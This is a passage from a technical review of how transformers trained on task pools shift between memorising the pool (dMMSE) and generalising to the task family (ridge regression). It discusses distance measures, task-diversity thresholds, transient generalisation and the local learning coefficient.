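After four such examples, the odds in favour of +1 rise from 11:1 to about 15,000:1, and the memorising predictor's estimate is 1.00. Ridge gives 1.2/4.25 = 0.28. The memorising predictor's error grows from 0.53 to 0.70, while ridge's shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02. Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.30.

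Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would have given exactly 0.3, but more data only pushes the weights towards a single stored task, as with the two coins.

If x stays at 1, real examples would scatter around 0.3. The memorising predictor would favour −1 about 27% of the time after one example and 12% after four. After sixteen examples, this would fall below 1%, and the predictor would almost always favour +1, the nearest stored slope.

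### Predictors for urns and Markov chains

In the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues, each urn holds m types of ball in fixed proportions, and the family spreads its probability evenly over all possible proportions. If type k has appeared n_k times, the memorising predictor weights each stored urn by

Π_k (p_k)^(n_k),

where p_k is that urn's probability for type k, and then averages the urns' forecasts. The generalising predictor needs only the counts. After n balls, its probability that the next one is of type k is

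(n_k + 1)/(n + m).

The added 1 is a *pseudo-count*, as if one ball of each type had appeared before the sequence began. With eight types and ten balls, four of them red, the forecast for red is 5/18, or about 0.28, and a type that has not yet appeared gets 1/18. With two types, the formula gives 61/102, or 0.598, the forecast in the coin example. The version that Wurgaft and colleagues print divides by the length of the sequence alone, so its forecasts would add up to more than one. A test built from the paper should divide by n + m instead.

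A Markov chain works like a set of urns, one for each current state. Gibson and colleagues draw the transition probabilities out of each of their ten states independently and evenly, so the generalising predictor counts only what has followed the current state:

(number of times state b has followed state a + 1)/(number of transitions out of state a + 10).

If the current state has occurred six times before and state 7 followed it on three of those occasions, the predicted probability of state 7 is 4/16. In a sequence of 256 symbols each state occurs about 26 times on average, so the pseudo-counts still affect the forecasts at the end. The memorising predictor weights each stored chain by the probability of the sequence so far under that chain, which is the probability of the first state times the probabilities of all the transitions since. It then uses these weights to average the chains'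 forecasts of the next state, given the current one.

These chains also allow cruder strategies. A network might count how often each state occurs and ignore the order, or use those counts to identify a stored chain and then retrieve its transitions. Gibson and colleagues add an ideal predictor for each of these strategies, for four in total. With only the two best predictors, a researcher could tell that a network matches neither, but not which strategy it uses instead.

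Wurgaft and colleagues also study a classification task in which the context consists of noisy items with labels, and the query is a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor compares the query with every stored item and does not use the context. The generalising predictor compares the query with the items in the context and gives most weight to the label of the closest match.

### Measuring the distance between predictions

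Raventós and colleagues compare a network f with an ideal predictor g through their mean squared difference,

Δ(f, g) = average over test sequences of (1/KD) Σₖ (fₖ − gₖ)²,

where K is the number of predictions in a sequence and D the dimension. For the running example KD is 128. Dividing by D makes problems of different dimensions easier to compare.

The formula at the start of the derivation shows that any network's expected loss on the family exceeds ridge's by exactly the mean squared difference between their predictions. On held-out tasks, the distance from ridge therefore adds no information beyond the loss. The same is true of the distance from dMMSE on seen tasks.

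The other two distances add information. After the first example in the two-slope case, a network that predicts 0.834 and one that predicts −0.354 are equally far from the ridge prediction of 0.24 and have the same expected loss over the family. Only the distance from the memorising predictor shows that the first network makes the error a memoriser would make.

For predicted probabilities, Gibson and colleagues use the KL divergence from the ideal predictor to the network, averaged over positions. In this direction, the divergence from the best generaliser is again the network's excess loss on held-out tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues average the KL divergence over both directions, so their distances are not excess losses. Their regression problems also have much less noise than those of Raventós and colleagues, with a variance of about 0.03 in eight dimensions compared with 0.25, so the raw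 distances in these two papers are not comparable.

### Relative distance

To place a network between the two ideal predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues define a *relative distance*,

d_rel = (r + 1)/2, where r = (d(h,G) − d(h,Mem)) / d(G,Mem).

Here h is the network, G is the generalising predictor, Mem is the memorising predictor and d measures distance. A network identical to G scores 0 and one identical to Mem scores 1.

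Suppose a network answers 0.40 after one example in the two-slope case. This answer is 0.16 from ridge's and 0.434 from the memorising predictor's, and the two ideal predictors' answers are 0.594 apart. This gives r = (0.16 − 0.434)/0.594 = −0.46 and d_rel = 0.27, so the network is closer to the generaliser. A mixture of 27% memoriser and 73% generaliser would give the same answer.

The formula assumes that the network lies on a line between the two ideal predictors. In this example, a network that ignores its context and always answers zero does not lie between them, and its score with squared distances is −0.40. Wurgaft and colleagues clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, so this network would score 0 and count as a perfect generaliser despite having learned nothing. They report that violations of the assumption are rare but do occur, for instance when a regression network gives a constant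 answer early in training.

As a safeguard, they build the mixture that d_rel implies and measure how far the network's predictions are from it. They apply their theory only to stages of training where this gap is in the lowest 10% of its range for regression, or the lowest 20% for the other two tasks. These cut-offs are rules of thumb. They also plot the two absolute distances alongside d_rel, so readers can see when a network is close to neither predictor.

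A network that lies between the two predictors is not necessarily mixing them in fixed proportions. The table shows three ways to reach an answer of about 0.4 after one example and what each gives after four, with d_rel in brackets.

| Model | After one example | After four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture of the two predictors | 0.40 (0.27) | 0.48 (0.27) |
| Blurred memoriser | 0.42 (0.30) | 0.39 (0.15) |
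| Bayesian predictor with half its prior on the pool and half on the family | 0.43 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.04) |

Wurgaft and colleagues use the fixed mixture in their theory of training. The blurred memoriser stores each slope as a normal distribution centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last model can rely on the family instead when the examples fit neither stored slope. The three are hard to tell apart after one example but not after four, so it helps to plot d_rel against the number of examples.

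Raventós and colleagues tested whether a transformer does well on new tasks only because it cannot store a large pool precisely. They compared it with a blurred memoriser, which replaces each pool vector with a normal distribution, and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. Although this choice favours the memoriser, the transformer still had lower error with pools of 8,192 tasks or more. Simple blurring therefore does not explain the transformer's performance at those pool sizes.

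### Why both seen and held-out tasks are necessary

The half-and-half predictor in the table also shows why one set of test tasks is not enough, because it recognises stored tasks when they fit and can also learn new ones. If the true slope is the stored +1 and four examples all have x = 1 and y = 1, the memorising predictor gives 1.00, ridge gives 0.94 and the half-and-half predictor gives 0.99. The half-and-half predictor's d_rel is then 0.77, compared with 0.04 after four examples from the held-out slope. A researcher would therefore call it mostly a memoriser after testing it only on seen tasks, but a generaliser after testing it only on held-out tasks.

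Gibson and colleagues combine the two kinds of test, weighting sequences from stored chains and sequences from new ones equally. This gives a single distance to each predictor, which is convenient for mapping how behaviour changes with pool size and training time. However, a network that followed the memoriser on stored chains and the generaliser on new ones would appear moderately far from both. Raventós and colleagues avoid this by reporting the distances on seen and new tasks separately.

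Distances can show which ideal predictor a network resembles only where the two predictors disagree. With the stored slope +1, ridge and the memorising predictor are 0.20 apart after one example and 0.06 apart after four, because both approach the true slope. After four examples, an error of 0.03 in the network's answer would therefore move d_rel by about half of its range. With the held-out slope, the gap grows from 0.59 after one example to 0.72 after four. Long contexts from held-out tasks therefore distinguish the two predictors most clearly, provided the pool is sparse. In the one-dimensional family with 1,000 stored slopes, the predictors nearly coincide on held-out tasks too, so no measure of distance can show which one a network resembles.

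Memorising and generalising predictors are easier to tell apart on seen tasks when the tasks are Markov chains. With 128 stored chains, Gibson and colleagues found that the best memorising predictor comes close to its final loss after about 100 symbols, while the best generalising one needs about 10,000 to reach a comparable loss. Their training sequences were 256 symbols long, well inside this range. The two cruder predictors are less useful at large pool sizes, where a network can seem close to both because both give nearly uniform forecasts.

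d(G,Mem) is therefore worth reporting with every relative distance. Researchers should also average the distances over many sequences before taking the ratio, because the ratio for a single prediction can be very unstable when the two ideal predictors nearly agree. For held-out tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues use 500 sequences, each from a different task.

### When the generalising predictor has no formula

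The memorising predictor is a sum over M stored tasks, so researchers can compute it whenever they can compute the probability of the context under each task. The generalising predictor averages over the whole family, and this average has a simple formula only for certain priors, such as the normal distribution. If the entries of w came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the dMMSE formula would stay the same but ridge regression would no longer be optimal.

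One way to approximate the ideal generaliser is to apply the dMMSE formula to a huge sample of new tasks. This works well for a single slope, but in eight dimensions even a sample of millions contains few or no vectors close to the true one.

Raventós and colleagues instead trained a reference network for the Laplace case. They drew a new vector for each training sequence and trained for 500,000 steps with 512 sequences per step, using 256 million vectors in all. Because no task repeats, storing individual tasks brings no advantage, and the training loss measures performance on new tasks. If training succeeds fully, the network approximates the Bayesian predictor for the task family, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes.

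The reference network should have the same architecture and training budget as the networks under test. It then shows how close such a network can get to the ideal with unlimited tasks, which is useful even when an exact formula for the ideal exists. Raventós and colleagues plot this network's distance from ridge regression for a smaller transformer, alongside the distances for the networks they trained on finite pools. If a network trained on a finite pool is as far from ridge as the reference network, the finite pool is probably not what limits it.

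Matching the reference network does not show that a network is close to optimal. The reference's loss is only an upper limit on the best achievable loss, and training can fail for reasons unrelated to the pool. If every network in a study is stuck on a loss plateau, those trained on finite pools will match the reference even though none of them has learned the task family. If a network trained on a finite pool clearly beats the reference on new tasks, the reference probably needs more training.

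When the reference is a trained network, matching it does not show what procedure the model uses. Ridge regression is a known calculation, but a trained network is another black box that may rely on shortcuts, and a model that matches it may have learned the same ones. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a related problem in natural language, where the true posterior is unknown, so researchers cannot separate Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorised templates. The paper uses artificial tasks with exact posteriors, so each of a network's predictions can be checked against Bayes' rule.

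Two reference networks will also differ slightly from each other, so a single one is unreliable for judging small distances. Training several and measuring the distances between them gives a baseline. Raventós and colleagues did this for weights. They trained four networks on separate streams of new tasks and used the distances between the six pairs as a baseline for the networks trained on finite pools. The same method works for predictions. If a network's distance from the reference is no larger than the usual distance between two references, it is no evidence that the finite pool made a difference.

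## Changing the number of training tasks

To find how many tasks a network needs before it stops relying on its pool, researchers train copies of the same network on pools of increasing size and compare each copy with the memorising and generalising predictors. The memorising predictor, dMMSE, changes with every pool, while the generalising predictor, ridge regression, stays the same because it does not depend on the pool. Most later work on regression starts from a sweep of pool sizes by Raventós and colleagues.

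### Setting up the sweep

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pool sizes on a doubling scale, up to far more tasks than the network is likely to store. The largest pool in this study had 2²⁰ tasks, about a million.
2. For each size, draw a pool, freeze it and train a new network on it, with everything else unchanged.
3. Measure each network's loss, and its distance from dMMSE and from ridge, on both seen and held-out tasks.
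4. Repeat the training with more sequences from pools of the same sizes.

The tasks are those of the running example, with 8 dimensions, 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. The base network, the eight-layer transformer introduced earlier, trains on batches of 256 sequences for 500,000 steps. The learning rate rises for the first half of training and then falls. The researchers tried three peak learning rates and kept the largest at which training was stable.

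Every network is trained on the same total number of sequences, so the number per task falls from 2 million with 64 tasks to about 7,800 with 2¹⁴ and 122 with 2²⁰. Keeping the number per task constant would require training 16,384 times as long on the largest pool as on the pool of 64.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, nested their task pools, so that each pool contains all the tasks of the smaller ones. Because the first task belongs to every pool, they could compare all their networks on the same seen task. But an unusual early draw also affects every pool, so nesting does not remove the need to repeat the sweep with new draws.

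### From dMMSE to ridge

With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the transformer's error closely follows dMMSE's. It predicts seen tasks about as well as any predictor can, but does much worse than ridge on new ones.

With larger pools, the transformer moves away from dMMSE and towards ridge on both seen and new tasks. Its error on seen tasks rises above the minimum, and its error on new tasks falls well below that of dMMSE. The two ideal predictors, dMMSE and ridge, also become more alike as the pool grows, but much more slowly. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the transformer is about as good as ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE is still clearly worse.

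### Locating the threshold

The change is gradual, so any cut-off based on the size of the error would be arbitrary. Raventós and colleagues instead looked at which way extra training moves the network. They raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, which doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences per task.

The extra sequences moved the network towards dMMSE and away from ridge with smaller pools, but closer to ridge with larger pools, on both seen and new tasks. If the distance from ridge is plotted against pool size, with one curve for each amount of training, the curves cross at the pool size where the direction changes. That pool size is the *task diversity threshold*. It lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) for the base network, and between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a small network with four layers of width 64.

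With a pool of 2¹⁰ tasks, the base network beats dMMSE on new tasks after the standard training run and looks like a partial generaliser. More training on the same pool moves it back towards memorisation. A sweep with only one training length would not have shown the direction of this change.

Physicists use a similar method, called finite-size scaling, to locate a phase transition by finding where curves measured in systems of different sizes cross. Here the number of sequences per task corresponds to system size. The researchers infer that the gradual change would become a sudden jump if this number were unlimited.

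Two checks confirm that the effect comes from the amount of data. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same crossing. Networks that saw the same number of sequences in batches of 128, 256 or 512 behaved alike at every pool size.

A pool of 2¹⁴ tasks at batch size 256 and a pool of 2¹⁵ at batch size 512 both provide about 7,800 sequences per task. Doubling the data moves the network trained on the smaller pool away from ridge and the one trained on the larger pool towards it, so the number of sequences per task cannot by itself explain the direction of the change.

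### A worse score on the training objective

The surprising part is that a network above the threshold does worse on its own training objective than dMMSE would.

The difference is large late in the sequence. With 2¹⁵ stored vectors, the true vector typically has about 99% of the posterior probability after 15 examples. The expected squared error of dMMSE on the last prediction is therefore close to 0.25, the variance of the noise, while that of ridge regression is a little over 0.5. A network that matches ridge regression makes about twice the lowest error it could achieve on these tasks.

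Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks closes this gap, as one would expect given that the network gets more opportunities to learn each vector. Above the threshold, more training moves the network closer to ridge instead of the better solution.

### Longer training and the early-stopping time

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the small network had trained too briefly to memorise a large pool. They trained it for two million steps at batch size 512, which is eight times the standard amount of data, and the threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Above the threshold, the learning curves closely resembled those of a network trained on unlimited tasks, and the final accuracy was similar.

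They also recorded the *early-stopping time* t*, the training step at which a network is closest to ridge. With small pools, the distance from ridge falls at first, reaches a minimum and then rises as the network approaches dMMSE. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, this minimum comes later as the pool grows, following roughly

t* ∝ M^0.47.

Doubling the pool therefore makes the minimum come about 1.4 times later. This rule fails above 2¹⁰ tasks, where the distance from ridge was still falling after two million steps, past the point where the rule puts the minimum. If larger pools only slowed memorisation, the rule should have held there too.

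This is good evidence against simple undertraining, though it does not rule out much slower memorisation that begins at larger pools. The break comes slightly below the threshold found from the crossing, so the two criteria do not agree exactly.

A comparison of weights points in the same direction. The researchers averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on a finite pool and one on unlimited tasks, and measured the *loss barrier*,

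L((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − (L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))/2,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss on the finite pool. A small barrier suggests that training led both networks to the same region of low loss. The barrier was small from about 2¹³ tasks upwards and large below that. This too is a rough match, since the small network's threshold is two to four times lower.

### Tasks between stored tasks

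A model's good average on new tasks could in principle come from those that lie near a stored task. To examine this, Raventós and colleagues built test tasks along paths between pairs of pool vectors wᵢ and wⱼ. For α between 0 and 1, they took the mixture αwᵢ + (1 − α)wⱼ and rescaled it to the average length of wᵢ and wⱼ.

Rescaling the average keeps the test fair. Two random vectors in eight dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so their average is only about 0.7 times as long as either one. A shorter vector produces smaller correct answers, so even a predictor that always answered zero would make smaller errors.

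The ends of each path are training tasks, and the middle is, on average, far from all of them. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer's error followed dMMSE's along the whole path and was much higher than ridge's in the middle. With 2¹⁰, its error in the middle was lower than dMMSE's but still higher than ridge's. With 2¹⁵, it matched ridge even in the middle, so closeness to training tasks does not explain the result.

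### Blurred memory

The comparison with a blurred memoriser, described earlier, counts against imprecise storage as the explanation for pools of 2¹³ tasks or more. If ε² is the variance of the blur around each stored vector w⁽ⁱ⁾, the estimate for that vector becomes

(XᵀX/σ² + I/ε²)⁻¹ (Xᵀy/σ² + w⁽ⁱ⁾/ε²),

which is ridge regression pulled towards w⁽ⁱ⁾ instead of towards zero. The predictor then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the stored vectors that fit the context better. As ε approaches zero it turns back into dMMSE, and if ε is very large its prior is much wider than the family.

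The test covers only blurring that adds variance ε² around each stored vector without shrinking the vector. The stored vectors already have variance 1, so the blurred prior has a total variance of about 1 + ε², which is too wide when ε is large. Multiplying each stored vector by √(1 − ε²) would correct this, and at ε = 1 the predictor would be exactly ridge regression. Comparing errors therefore could not exclude every predictor that uses this scaling.

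### Dimension, weight decay and network size

Raventós and colleagues repeated the sweep with other tasks and networks. The threshold moved as follows:

| Change | Network | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | 12 layers, width 256 | Rises: about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |
| Vector entries from a Laplace distribution | Base | Unchanged: 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| Stronger weight decay | Base | Falls |
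| Greater width | Base | No clear change |
| Greater width | Small | Rises |
| More layers | Small | Rises |

The comparison across dimensions lengthened the context and increased the noise in proportion to the dimension. The threshold grew roughly linearly with dimension, more slowly than the number of vectors needed to cover the family, which grows exponentially. With 2²⁰ tasks, the network stayed about equally close to ridge in every dimension, but dMMSE did not. If each threshold is known only to within a factor of two, its increase from 8 to 32 dimensions could be anywhere from twofold to eightfold.

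Increasing weight decay over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, so networks stopped memorising at a smaller pool size. Above the threshold, however, networks with stronger weight decay made predictions further from ridge and solved new tasks less accurately. A low threshold therefore does not show that a network solves new tasks well, and researchers should report the error on new tasks alongside it.

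The effects of width and depth suggest that a larger network can memorise a larger pool. Raventós and colleagues suspect that capacity still limits the small network but no longer limits the base network. Later results mostly support an effect of size. Carroll and colleagues found that the threshold rose slightly with size across four two-layer networks, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider MLP blocks memorised larger pools. A threshold measured on a small network may therefore be too low for a larger one.

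### Replications

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 512 on about 154 million sequences, with half the noise variance. With up to 128 tasks, the final network behaved like dMMSE, and with 362 or more, it behaved like ridge. With 182 or 256 tasks, it ended up between the two, and its loss was still falling slowly.

This threshold is roughly 64 times lower than that of the base network in the original study, but the two are defined differently. Carroll and colleagues classify networks by their final predictions and do not look for the number of tasks at which the error curves for two amounts of training cross. With 362 to 724 tasks, their networks had the lowest error on new tasks after 28,000 to 40,000 of the 150,000 training steps. The minimum came near the end of training only with 1,024 tasks or more. If longer training had to keep helping on new tasks, their threshold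 would be closer to 1,000 tasks. These minima come from single training runs, and noise can easily shift the lowest point of a nearly flat curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same change from memorising to generalising in urn, regression and classification tasks. They tested 72 combinations of context length, dimension and MLP width, with 11 training runs for each. The effect of pool size is therefore not limited to regression or to one network.

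Simplified, mathematically solvable models behave similarly. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily whatever the pool size. With ten dimensions, the loss on new tasks rises during training when the pool has 10 tasks but falls throughout when it has 100.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two attention models, a kernel learner and a feature learner, on pools of 24 to 192 tasks, with the total number of training sequences fixed at 1.2 million. Larger pools narrowed the gap between seen and new tasks for both models. The kernel learner became less accurate on seen tasks as it improved on new ones, as did the transformers in the regression sweep, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks. The loss of accuracy on seen tasks may therefore depend on the type of model.

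*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a truly sharp transition for linear attention, a simplified form of attention, in the limit of very long contexts and very large training sets. The transition occurs when the number of tasks equals the number of independent directions in which the tasks vary. With fewer tasks, the pool leaves out some directions. In the running example, the threshold would be only 8 tasks, so this is unlikely to be the same transition as the one near 2¹⁴.

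### Moving closer to both predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute a claim they attribute to Raventós and colleagues, that above the threshold a transformer only gets closer to the generalising predictor, however long it trains. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks still generalised after 100,000 steps and were still approaching ridge, but they were approaching dMMSE faster, so their relative distance rose towards the memorising end.

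Both observations can be true at once. Suppose ridge and dMMSE are 0.50 apart, and a network starts 0.20 from ridge and 0.60 from dMMSE. Its relative distance is 0.10. If further training reduces the two distances to 0.10 and 0.45, the network's distance from ridge halves, but its relative distance rises to 0.15.

The rise in relative distance still shows that the networks took on some of the memorising predictor's behaviour while they improved on new tasks. If they had only become less noisy, they would also have moved closer to both predictors, but their relative distance would have stayed the same or fallen.

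This weakens the idea that training above the threshold leads purely towards ridge. It does not overturn the crossing found in the original sweep, which concerns the absolute distance from ridge and pools of more than 16,000 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues think that the distance from ridge would eventually start to grow for every pool size they examined, but their runs with larger pools ended before that happened.

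### Is the network "non-Bayesian"?

The title of the original study calls this kind of learning "non-Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues were testing the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. Their results support the idea below the threshold, but it fails for larger pools, where the network's predictions differ from those of the Bayesian predictor for the pool.

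The same network closely matches ridge regression, the Bayesian predictor for the whole task family. In the Laplace version of the experiment, the network also comes close to the best predictor for the family. The paper calls the network non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution, but that label would be wrong with respect to the whole family.

The remaining disagreement is about why training produces a predictor with the family's prior when the data came only from the pool. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference between the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor is

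η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_Mem^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss on seen tasks is than the generaliser's. K_Mem and K_G are the complexities of the memorising predictor and the generaliser, measured as the compressed size of their code and data. A large pool makes the memorising predictor more complex, because it has to store every task, and this lowers its prior probability. On this account, a Bayesian learner with a bias towards simplicity can choose the generaliser.

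A rough calculation for the running example shows that simplicity alone is not enough. A sequence of 16 pairs carries about 22 bits of information about w. A predictor that uses only the task family has to infer all of it from the sequence, while one that stores a pool of 2¹⁵ tasks needs at most 15 bits to identify the task. The pool therefore saves at least 7 bits of log loss per sequence. Storing the pool takes about 8.4 million bits, at 32 bits for each of its 262,144 numbers. The total saving would reach that size after about 1.2 million sequences, less than 1% of the standard training run. An ideal Bayesian learner with this preference for short descriptions would therefore have switched to memorising early in training.

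Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this with the exponent 1 − α, which makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of steps. When they removed it, their model predicted memorisation much too early. They estimate α, β and γ from the networks' behaviour, and the model then predicts the regression networks' outputs very well (mean R² of 0.97). In three of the classification conditions, they also had to multiply the generalising predictor's estimated size by five. Their model describes these networks as Bayesian learners that use evidence inefficiently.

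Carroll and colleagues start from a related theory but reach a different conclusion. If training followed Bayesian inference over the network's weights, it should always end up at the memorising solution, which is more accurate. Their networks instead stayed at the ridge solution above the threshold, which they call "non-Bayesian pre-training". In their view, training departs from Bayesian inference in how it selects a solution.

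### What finite training leaves open

The claim that a transition is sharp concerns unlimited training, but experiments can only train for a finite time. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their learning rate decays during training. A network barely changes when its learning rate is close to zero, so a curve that is flat at the end of training does not show that it would stay flat if training continued at a higher rate.

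The threshold could also be rising too slowly for the sweep to detect. If it grew with the fourth root of the amount of data, an eightfold increase in data would raise it by a factor of only 1.7, and it could remain between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. A thousandfold increase would raise it by a factor of 5.6. If this growth continued, any fixed pool would eventually fall below the threshold, and every network would memorise its pool with enough training.

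For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues found that generalisation lasts longer as the number of training tasks, M, approaches an upper threshold M₂ from below. The duration grows roughly as 1/(M₂ − M)², so halving the gap between M and M₂ makes the network generalise for about four times as long. We therefore cannot tell from a finite training run whether a pool is just below M₂ or above it.

Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why their networks stay at ridge instead of memorising the training tasks. Limited capacity is possible, but 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million weights. More training might still lead to memorisation, although near the threshold the error on new tasks reached its minimum long before the end of the run. The network may also lose its ability to change. In a similar network, many weights had collapsed towards zero by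 a stage that roughly coincides with the threshold.

Until longer runs settle the matter, a threshold should be reported with the network, the criterion and the amount of training. For the base network, the threshold is between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for training runs of 128 to 512 million sequences.

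## Repeating the test during training

Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 64 regression tasks for 150,000 steps. Its errors on new tasks were smallest after about 9,200 steps. By the end it behaved like dMMSE, the memorising predictor, so its errors on new tasks had risen. This pattern, in which a network solves held-out tasks at one stage of training and later loses the ability, is called *transient generalisation*. Researchers cannot detect it from the training loss, which keeps falling, or from a single test at the end, which would find only memorisation. They therefore have to repeat the held-out test during training.

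### The first demonstration

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, were the first to show that a transformer can lose its ability to learn from context even when that ability solves every training problem. Each of their training sequences contains eight labelled images and a query image, all of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Three of the eight show the same character as the query, three show one other character, and the remaining two show one further character each. Each of the 1,600 characters keeps the same label in every sequence, so the network can answer either by copying the label of a matching image in the context or by recalling the label from its weights.

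The main test shows four images each of two characters and labels the two characters 0 and 1 at random. Recalled labels do not help, so a network that ignores the context can do no better than chance (50%). A companion test leaves the query's character out of the context, so the network can succeed only by recall.

This is a loose version of a held-out test. A task here is an assignment of labels to characters, and training uses a single assignment instead of a pool drawn from a family. The test characters also appear in training. A good score therefore means that the network can learn new labels from its context, but the test doesn't measure how well it handles new characters.

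In a network with 12 layers of width 64, accuracy on the new labels rose to a peak and then gradually declined, while recall slowly improved. The network answered the training sequences correctly, and its training loss kept falling. Runs from two random seeds behaved alike. Each run lasted up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences, and so used at most 1.6 billion of the more than 10²⁷ possible sequences. Repeated sequences therefore cannot explain the change.

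Chan and colleagues (2022) had used the same set-up but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability looked permanent. They had seen it fade in other runs, where some training sequences contained no image of the query's character. A network has to use recall on those sequences, so a shift to recall was to be expected. In Singh and colleagues' runs, the context always contained the answer.

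Singh and colleagues suggest that recall replaces copying, even when both give the right answer, because it makes the network slightly more confident, and even small gains in confidence reduce the log loss. A network that copies would be less confident because attention always gives some weight to the wrong images. They had not tested this explanation.

### What delays the loss, and what prevents it

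The decline appeared in nearly every variant they tried, but its speed varied:

| Change | Peak accuracy on new labels | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More images per character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| Deeper network | No clear trend | About the same |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Comes much later | Slow |

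The number of characters plays a role similar to pool size. To separate its effect from that of the amount of data, the researchers compared two sets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. The set with more characters produced a higher peak and a slower decline, perhaps because each character appeared less often in training.

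They also replaced the images with word vectors taken from LLaMA, a family of language models. The ability faded on all eight of the resulting datasets, and faster than with images. The networks were still small and the labelling problem was artificial, so the result does not show that language models lose the ability in ordinary training.

The most effective remedy was *L2 regularisation*, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss. Raising the coefficient slowed the decline and then prevented it for as long as the researchers trained, but the decline returned at coefficients above 0.0001.

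With regularisation, the training loss also levelled off at a higher value, and the network could recall few or none of the training labels. A developer who wants a network that both recalls training labels and learns new ones therefore cannot rely on regularisation. The only effective way Singh and colleagues found to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

A stricter test detected the loss earlier. It swaps the usual labels of two characters, so a network that uses the context and one that recalls labels from training give opposite answers. With 12,800 characters and fixed image features, accuracy on swapped labels rose above 50% and then clearly fell, while the standard test on the same network did not yet show a decline. The standard test, which uses the labels 0 and 1, is easier because the recalled label is not one of the two permitted answers.

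### From ridge regression to dMMSE

Panwar and colleagues (2024) noticed that error on new regression tasks can fall and then rise again during training, and Carroll and colleagues later examined this in detail. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. With 6 or 8 tasks, the error fell only part of the way, and with 182 or 256, it had risen only part of the way by the end of training.

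To follow these changes, they used *joint trajectory principal component analysis*. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Here each point is one network at one moment in training:

1. Choose 512 sequences from a task that belongs to every training pool.
2. At each saved checkpoint, record the network's 16 predictions on each sequence. This gives a list of 8,192 numbers, which serves as one point.
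3. Combine the points from all training runs and find the directions of greatest variation.
4. Plot each run as a path along the first two directions, and mark where dMMSE and ridge would lie.

The second direction matched the difference between dMMSE and ridge, even though the analysis used these ideal predictors only in its last step and could have found directions unrelated to them. With very small pools, the paths led straight to dMMSE. With intermediate pools, they bent towards ridge on the way, more strongly as the pool grew. With large pools, they went to ridge and stayed there.

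The bend is visible even though all the sequences come from a task seen in training. It comes mainly from the third to fifth predictions in each sequence, where the two ideal predictors still disagree.

The first two directions capture only 27.5% of the variation, and such plots can mislead because principal component analysis turns even a random walk into smooth curves with turning points. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend only because the error on new tasks reaches its minimum at the same time. The paths also look different when the analysis uses only evenly spaced checkpoints. The method is best suited to settings without known ideal predictors, where it can show that training runs diverge. Researchers then need held-out scores to interpret the divergence.

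### The local learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues explain the drift as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that changes during training. They measure complexity with the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which is roughly a count of the weights that matter. The LLC is low for a simple solution, where the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, and it is higher when the weights have to be set more precisely to keep the loss low.

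The estimate is

LLC ≈ c × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at the trained weights).

The constant c is a setting of the sampling method and is 30 in these experiments. The nearby weights come from a random walk that starts at the trained weights and favours low loss. If the loss along the walk is on average 0.5 higher than at the trained weights, the LLC is 30 × 0.5 = 15.

In the Bayesian theory behind this measure, the preferred solution after n training samples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

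n × loss + LLC × ln n.

The first term grows much faster than the second, so accuracy matters more as the data accumulate. Suppose the ridge solution has a loss 0.01 higher than dMMSE and an LLC 20 lower. The ridge solution is then preferred up to about 20,000 samples, and dMMSE is preferred after that. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, the switch happens at about 250,000 samples. Larger pools shrink the difference in loss and so delay the switch.

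The measurements partly support this explanation. As the pool grew, the loss advantage of dMMSE shrank and the LLC of the networks that had learned dMMSE rose, passing that of the ridge networks at about the pool sizes where transient generalisation begins. But the LLC stopped rising above 32 tasks, although dMMSE has to store more vectors for larger pools, and the researchers suspect that those networks only approximate dMMSE. No network reached dMMSE for large pools, so its LLC could not be measured there. The theory therefore gives the right order of events but does not predict their timing.

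### A map of pool size and training time

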